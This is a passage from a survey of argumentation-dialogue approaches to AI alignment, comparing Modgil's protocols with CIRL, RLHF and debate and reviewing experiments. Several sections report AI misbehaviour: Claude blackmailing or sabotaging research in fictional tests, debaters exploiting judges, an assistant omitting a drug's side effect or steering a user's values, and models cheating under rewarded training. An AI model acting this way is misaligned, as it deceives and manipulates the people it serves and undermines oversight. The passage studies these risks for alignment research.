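By 2024, Modgil and his co-authors were presenting dialogue as a partner for value learning. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as one of the most prominent approaches to alignment, and offer dialogue as a way to carry it out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues introduced CIRL in 2016 as a game in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the expected value of the same total:

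Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the actions of the human and the robot, and γ is a number below one that gives later rewards less weight. The reward R also depends on θ, the human's values, which the human knows but the robot has to infer. Because the robot's success depends on values it is unsure about, it often does better by asking before it acts.

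Dialogue would give the robot more to learn from. In the holiday example, the assistant asked "why?" and learned of a concern about labour practices that it might never have found in a list of past bookings. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues compare CIRL to the way young children pick up values through observation, questions and instruction. But they say the analogy fails because people expect AI systems to do complex tasks, often beyond human abilities, while they are still learning.

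But CIRL assumes that the person knows her own values from the start, which is one of the assumptions Modgil criticised in 2017. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues hope that dialogue will help users refine their ethical positions. If it does, the user's values (θ) can change during the game, and an AI scored on her final values could do better by steering her towards ones that are easy to satisfy. The 2024 paper does not deal with this problem.

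### How RLHF and debate compare

Neither the 2017 paper nor the 2024 paper discusses RLHF or debate, so the comparison that follows is not Modgil's own.

In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. Developers use the answers to train a reward model, which gives each output a score r, and then train the AI to produce outputs with high scores. A standard formula links the scores to people's choices:

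P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the formula puts A's score about 0.85 above B's. An AI that only maximised the score would choose A every time, and the other 30% would have no influence on the choice. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues more generally that pooling feedback in a single reward model risks suppressing minority preferences. The score also doesn't record why anyone preferred A. In an argumentation framework, the minority's argument remains in the framework, and a later argument can reinstate it.

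Debate is for questions that are too hard for a judge to answer unaided. In the 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner, which earns the reward. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one, and supported this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can solve problems in the class NP by checking a single model's proof, and problems in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class, by watching two perfect debaters. Modgil's guarantee for dialogues also assumes perfect play, but it requires honest participants too, which debate does not because each model gains by exposing the other.

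| Method | What people supply | What earns the AI a reward | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | behaviour, answers and instructions | satisfying values that it has to infer | the AI, on its best estimate of the person's values |
| RLHF | comparisons between outputs | outputs that the reward model scores highly | the raters in training, and the AI in use |
| Debate | a verdict on who won | winning the verdict | the judge |
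| Modgil's dialogues | arguments, values and preferences | Modgil's papers do not say | the person and the AI together |

Modgil's protocols have no reward because they govern conversations with a model that is already trained, whereas RLHF and debate are ways to train one. A company could therefore use RLHF to train a model for Modgil's dialogues. But as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, the human judgements behind RLHF can favour sycophantic answers, and a sycophantic model is a poor partner in an inquiry.

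The table also oversimplifies the question of who decides. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that RLHF and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles, both fall short where people reasonably disagree about morality. According to a summary by their research group, MINT's *Paper in AI & Society* (2025), they conclude that neither method sufficiently justifies controversial outputs or makes them politically legitimate. Dialogue can at least supply reasons, but an agreement between one user and her assistant has no authority over anyone else, and most of the examples from Modgil and his colleagues have only one user.

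### What the debate experiments suggest

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues rejected persuasion dialogues because they are adversarial. Debate relies on rivalry as a safeguard, so experiments on debate can help show what Modgil's approach might gain or lose by avoiding rivalry.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), short debates failed to make judges more accurate in early experiments on reading comprehension. Debate beat advice from a single adviser when the debaters could consult a text that the judge couldn't see. The paper itself finds that debate helps human judges but not weaker AI ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports better results with AI judges, but it covers only questions with verifiable answers.

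*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) comes closer to the disputes that interest Modgil. Participants with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after they heard two AI systems argue opposite sides, but fell by 1.3% after they consulted a single AI adviser. SocrAPP, the Socratic model in the 2024 paper, would also be a single AI, although its job would be to explore several positions. An inquiry might therefore work better with two AI participants that start from different views, which Modgil's approach could accommodate. Still, the participants were judging facts, and nobody can score a person's accuracy on a moral question such as whether the right to life outranks the right to choose.

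A judge in a debate also has an easier task than a user in one of Modgil's dialogues. Mercier and Sperber find that people assess arguments well when they have no stake in the outcome. People with an opinion to defend tend to look for ways to rebut the other side's arguments. The user who proposes a ban on abortion has to assess objections to her position while defending it.

### Teaching a model the reasons

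RLHF traditionally teaches a model which outputs people prefer. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, have found that it can help to teach the reasons too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in fictional tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

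In another set of examples, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant answered in line with Anthropic's "constitution", a document about how Claude should behave. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice did as much good as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

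Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers, though they don't claim to fully understand the effect. If they are right, this supports Modgil's view that an AI needs the reasons behind people's values. But this teaching is one-way. Anthropic supplied the principles and Claude wrote the conversations, so no real user could object to an argument or be persuaded by one. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

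### Can the AI be trusted as a partner?

Modgil's guarantee depends on the participants being honest, but making an AI honest is part of alignment. If people already knew that an AI was honest and wanted to help, much of the alignment problem would be solved.

The protocols offer some protection against lies. Anyone can ask why a claim is true, question the reliability of a source or point out a contradiction, and a false claim fails if another participant can rebut it. Omissions are harder to catch, because the guarantee covers only what the participants have said. An AI could help a patient choose between two drugs without mentioning that one causes insomnia, and the patient might choose the wrong one. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also describe a version of the guarantee that covers everything the participants believe, but it requires perfect play, and an AI that withholds the side effect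 isn't playing perfectly. In a debate, a rival model with the same information would have a reason to mention the insomnia. Modgil wants AI systems in these conversations because they have access to much more information than people do, but this also makes it hard for people to notice what an AI has left out.

Even an AI that argues honestly might not act on its conclusions. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, tested whether the advice that models give matches the values they state. For each dilemma, a model said which of ten basic values, such as security and achievement, it would encourage in advising the user. It then gave advice in two ways, once immediately and once after reasoning in four written steps. An AI judge recorded the values that each piece of advice encouraged or discouraged. A perfect match with the stated values would score 1, and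 random answers scored about 0.3. These are the results for 500 dilemmas:

| Model | Immediate advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

Reasoning moved three of the four models further from their stated values. A model that thinks about a case may have good grounds for departing from its first answer, so this does not show that reasoning made the advice worse. But reconsideration may not fully explain the shift, because GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. The models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and the "actions" were only advice.

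Rakshit and colleagues got better results when AI agents corrected the final advice than when they corrected the reasoning, which suggests that someone should check the decision as well as the argument. A user can easily see whether her assistant has planned the trip to Miami. But Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also want AI systems to apply what they learn from dialogues to later decisions, and they propose no way to check this. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got more encouraging results, since training Claude on ethical advice changed what it did when acting for itself in the tests. The difference may be that they trained their model on good reasoning, while Rakshit and colleagues only prompted theirs to reason.

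An honest AI could also persuade people when it should be exploring the question with them, as SocrAPP's one-sided choice of evidence suggested. The skills an AI needs for a useful inquiry would help it steer the discussion too. Modgil lists research on "opponent models", which represent what the other participant believes, as relevant to choosing moves in a dialogue. Such a model could help an AI find the objection a user most needs to consider, or the one most likely to make her give in.

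The debate literature gives some reason to take this seriously. Debaters trained by reinforcement learning also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, according to the paper on human and AI judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* mentions checklists as one proposed remedy for biased judgement, and critical questions are a kind of checklist. A user could go through them herself and see which ones the AI had avoided. If the participants made every permitted move, the AI could no longer mislead by being selective. But many answers to critical questions would be arguments with critical questions of their own, so few users would get to the end.

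## What has been proved, built and tested so far?

The theorems about dialogue assume that everyone knows what the arguments are and how they conflict. An AI talking to real people has to work this out from ordinary sentences. It must also recognise the kind of argument, or scheme, being used, because each scheme has its own critical questions. Modgil and two colleagues at King's College London, Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli and Oana Cocarascu, have tested how well language models do this.

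### Can a model tell what kind of argument it has read?

They first needed a collection of arguments with known schemes. For *EthiX* (2024), Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil took arguments from 22 debates on Kialo, a moderated debating website, on topics such as euthanasia, cloning and whether to create an artificial general intelligence. They labelled each argument with a scheme from a catalogue of more than 60 by the philosopher Douglas Walton and others. To choose the scheme, they used a key like those for identifying plants, with questions such as whether the argument relies on a source's opinion or recommends an action. They found 45 schemes and kept the eight most common, which left 686 arguments.

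The labelling was hard. In 52% of the arguments, the conclusion was unstated, so the annotators had to supply it from the debate. Some arguments fit two schemes. For example, one contributor to the abortion debate argued that the war on drugs shows why prohibition doesn't work, which could be an argument from example or from analogy. A second annotator labelled about 13% of the arguments, and the two annotators' agreement had a kappa of 0.523, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

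The three then trained six older language models on most of the collection and tested them on a fifth of it. The best, ERNIE, had an F1 score of 0.63, compared with 0.08 for random guessing. A score of 1 would mean finding every instance of every scheme without false alarms. The best average score fell to 0.52 on debates the models had not seen in training.

A year later, *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2025) tested seven general-purpose models on the task without training them for it. Some prompts included two examples of each scheme, formal definitions, or descriptions written by ChatGPT. The paper also used a second collection of arguments, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written to fit given schemes. The table gives each model's best F1 score across all prompts.

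| Model | Human arguments, seven schemes | Human arguments, four schemes | AI-written arguments, the same four schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Grok-2 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

The scheme is nearly explicit in the AI-written arguments. In one, a Dr Volkow is described as "an expert in neuroscience" before her opinion is given, while a person on Kialo just mentions the World Health Organization. Claude's score of 0.65 and ERNIE's 0.63 aren't strictly comparable, because the 2025 study merged good and bad consequences into one scheme, so Claude had seven options and ERNIE had eight. Examples in the prompt helped more than definitions did. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made no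 difference or lowered scores, and without examples it reduced Claude's from 0.56 to 0.50. Claude still scored 0.62 on enthymemes alone, so missing conclusions caused less trouble than one might expect.

The models most often misread arguments from cause to effect, probably because many other schemes also involve causes, followed by appeals to experts. For example, a model might classify "Masks reduce Covid transmission according to WHO" as an argument from good consequences. In a dialogue, it would then ask whether masks have drawbacks when it should ask how good the WHO's evidence is. Both questions are sensible, and trained annotators also disagree about such cases, so the scores may understate how well the models would do in conversation. The study didn't test that, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues leave the use of schemes in dialogue to future work. Newer models have replaced all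 seven, so the table is also a poor guide to what AI can do now.

Other researchers have studied harder versions of the task. *Mining Complex Patterns of Argumentative Reasoning in Natural Language Dialogue* (2025) presents QT-Schemes, a collection of 441 arguments from dialogue, labelled with 24 schemes. *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models on choosing the right component of an argument and found clear limitations.

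### Can models judge a debate, or win one?

Once an AI has recognised the arguments, it has to keep track of which ones survive. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) gave four models a plain list of the arguments from a debate and asked them to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. The list didn't show which arguments attacked or supported which.

They compared the answers with QuAD, a method that gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. Every argument here started at 0.5. An attacker of strength 0.5 halves that to 0.25. If a third argument attacks the attacker, the attacker's strength drops to 0.25 and the original argument recovers to 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375. This is a graded version of how one argument defends another in Dung's frameworks.

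With plain instructions, the models' rankings correlated with QuAD's at only 0.11 on average, where 1 would mean the same order. Three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised this to 0.46 on short debates from Debatepedia, an online collection, and to 0.35 on the jurors' arguments in the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The models' rankings also depended on the order of the arguments. When the researchers shuffled the arguments without changing which attacked which, Llama 3's correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on Debatepedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play.

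QuAD scores don't depend on whether an argument is true, so a model would lose points for giving a false one a lower score. The models were better at listing which arguments attack or support others, with an F1 score of 0.71 on Debatepedia after the worked examples. This suggests that the language model could read the debate and an ordinary program could calculate the result. But the model's mistakes would carry over into the calculation, and one missed attack can reverse a conclusion.

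In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had language models and people debate using a formal persuasion dialogue that Prakken designed. Thirteen computer science students and nine set-ups of three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium) held 192 debates about the role of government in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Debaters could make claims, ask why, give reasons, question, concede or retract. More than 3,000 crowdworkers then compared excerpts and said which speaker was more persuasive.

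The crowdworkers ranked all nine model set-ups above all thirteen students. In the ranking by debates won, a student came first, and GPT-4o with access to a store of political arguments, which the crowdworkers had ranked first, came thirteenth. Robinson and colleagues conclude that models sound more persuasive than their arguments justify. They report that people took six of the top ten places by debates won, but their published ranking shows five. The bottom eight in that ranking were all students, so the models did better than the average student on both measures.

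The rule for winning matters even more. A debater lost if it conceded the opponent's opening claim or retracted its own, and if neither side did so, the debate was a draw. Each model judged for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, and one that never gave in couldn't lose, however bad its arguments were. Modgil's protocol instead calculates who is winning from the replies each move has received. A partner in an inquiry should also be ready to concede a good point, so a high place in this ranking isn't obviously a recommendation. Still, the gap between the rankings is a warning against judging such dialogues by how convincing people find them.

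### Systems for doctors and patients

Modgil has spent longest building argumentation systems for medicine. *Deliberation Dialogues for Reasoning about Safety Critical Actions* (Tolchinsky, Modgil and colleagues, 2012) describes ProCLAIM, a model for deliberation, in which participants decide together what to do. Its main application was organ transplantation. Doctors at the donor's hospital may reject an organ that doctors elsewhere could safely use, and ProCLAIM lets software agents representing both sides argue about whether the organ is safe to transplant.

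A program called the mediator runs the discussion. If a hospital offers a lung from a donor who smoked, the mediator shows the participants which moves they can make, such as objecting that smoking may have damaged the lung or replying that tests found no disease. It rejects irrelevant arguments, then evaluates the rest to decide whether the transplant should go ahead. It can draw on the official criteria for accepting organs, a record of earlier transplants and the arguments made about them, and the reputations of the transplant units. A doctor with a good record might therefore win an argument against the general guideline.

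The researchers believed the system could increase the number of organs available, but the 2012 paper doesn't test this. It lacks the most important evidence, which would be a comparison of decisions made with and without the system. Its main contribution is the set of schemes and critical questions that makes the deliberation possible.

CONSULT, a later project, was for patients managing their own chronic conditions. Modgil lists a first description, written with Nadin Kökciyan, Isabel Sassoon, Elizabeth Sklar, Simon Parsons and others, and a demonstration program, both from 2018. The program reasoned with metalevel frameworks, in which statements such as "A defeats B" become arguments that other arguments can attack. In 2020, five members of the team published a method for generating explanations suited to a field such as medicine. Further work on medical decisions followed in 2024. These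 papers describe how the system reasons but don't establish whether patients who used it made better choices.

Other groups are working on the same problem. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes a prototype web application in which medical experts with different knowledge reach a recommendation together. The system can use the record of their dialogue to explain the result. This is close to the inquiry Modgil and his colleagues want, although the participants are all human experts.

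### Explaining a decision and contesting it

An argument graph can explain a decision because it contains the reasons that produced it. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a scheme for proposing a treatment, where whether each proposal holds depends on the answers to its critical questions.

| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| A: take ibuprofen, which relieves back pain | B |
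| B: take paracetamol, which relieves back pain | A |
| C: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and yours is already high | A |

Nothing attacks C, so C defeats A and the system recommends paracetamol. To explain this, it only has to trace the attacks, which show that it rejected ibuprofen because of the patient's blood pressure. The patient can then contest that reason. If she replies that she took the reading just after running for a bus, and that her readings are normally fine, her argument defeats C. A and B are now tied, so the system should offer her the choice. This kind of explanation gives her something specific to dispute, and the calculation shows whether her objection changes the result.

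Much of the work on contestable AI is by Francesca Toni, who led the 2011 working group with Modgil, and by Antonio Rago and their colleagues. In 2025 they and Gabriel Freedman presented "argumentative" language models for checking factual claims. Sanayei and colleagues describe the method as building an argumentation framework from a model's reasoning and then evaluating the framework with a graded semantics, one of the family of methods that includes QuAD.

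With QuAD, a reader could contest such a verdict without knowing anything about the language model's internals. For example, a claim that starts at 0.5, with one supporter and one attacker each of strength 0.5, stays at 0.5. If the reader adds a good objection to the attacker, the attacker's strength halves and the claim rises to about 0.56.

The graph shows exactly how the result was calculated. The weakness of the approach is that, when a language model has written the arguments, the graph can't show why the model chose those and left others out.

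### What if ethical theories disagree?

Modgil has also worked on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to decide when ethical theories conflict and nobody is sure which is right. This work, with Jazon Szabo and others, uses numbers where the dialogues use arguments. Each theory t gives an action a a score t(a), and has a weight c(t), which may be one person's confidence in the theory or the share of a population that supports it. The standard method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, picks the action with the highest weighted average:

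Σₜ c(t) × t(a)

This method is open to fanaticism, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes determines the outcome because its scores are enormous. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.99 gives an action 10 points, and a theory with a weight of 0.01 gives it −10,000. The average is 9.9 − 100, or about −90, so the action scores very badly. Szabo, Criado and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define the problem mathematically and propose two methods that avoid it. One averages the scores after trimming the extremes, and the other uses the median, which in this example is 10.

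The median does not account for how much is at stake for the minority. If 40% of people think an action is an atrocity and 60% think it slightly better than doing nothing, the median view is that of the 60%. It is hard to limit the influence of a fanatical minority without also discounting a minority with a serious complaint.

Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weight given to each moral theory should also depend on the situation. Theories that judge actions by their consequences should get less weight when nobody can predict the consequences, and rule-based theories should get less in unforeseen cases, such as an ambulance entering a park where vehicles are banned.

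In their example, a small robot reaches two burning rooms in a hospital and can save the contents of only one. The left room holds insulin, which is scarce because the country is under blockade, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The robot consults two theories. Under act utilitarianism, weighted 0.6, it calculates the consequences of each action. Under two-level utilitarianism, weighted 0.4, it follows rules where they apply and calculates only where they don't. The second theory includes a rule about saving lives, which covers the patient, but the robot still has to calculate the value of the insulin. The robot has little computing power, so Szabo and Modgil multiply a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever it relies on calculation, then rescale the weights for each room to add up to 1.

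| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
|---|---|---|
| Score from act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Score from two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Original weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Original average | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Adjusted weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Adjusted average | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the left room higher, yet the robot now goes to the right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires that if every theory ranks one action above another, the overall ranking must do so too. Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem arises whenever the context can produce any set of weights and the method of combining scores is suitably responsive to them, as the standard method is. The proof relies on the fact that one theory's score for the worse action can exceed another theory's score for the better one. Here, two-level utilitarianism gives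 the patient 3 and act utilitarianism gives the insulin 1. If nearly all the weight goes to two-level utilitarianism when judging the right room and to act utilitarianism when judging the left, the right room wins by about 3 to 1.

Szabo and Modgil consider this a form of Simpson's paradox, not a fault. In the well-known case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than men overall, although individual departments admitted a larger share of women, because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains the reversal, but it doesn't show that the robot is right to follow the average. The figures for each department are the better guide to how Berkeley treated women, and the corresponding figures here are the theories' own verdicts, which favour the insulin.

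A better defence of the robot's choice is that both theories prefer the insulin because of the same unreliable forecast about the blockade, so their agreement should count for less than it seems to. But the calculation doesn't capture this. It shrinks both weights for the left room by the same factor, then rescales them to their original values, so the insulin keeps its full score of 2.2 despite the doubtful forecast. The robot's choice changes only because the patient's score goes up.

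Szabo and Modgil don't claim that people do or should adjust their weights in this way. They suggest that dialogue could supply the reasons that such numbers leave out. In their example, an assistant called PAL helps Sally choose between holidays in Malaga and Lanzarote. She favours Malaga after asking about carbon footprints, and PAL reminds her that she has previously put good-value hotels first, which favours Lanzarote. Sally replies that she will hardly be in the hotel, so sustainability matters more this time. PAL learns which value she ranks higher on this trip and why, which helps it judge whether the same ranking would apply to a week of skiing or a business trip. Szabo and Modgil plan to combine their work on moral uncertainty with the argumentation dialogues, but PAL, like SocrAPP, is still hypothetical.
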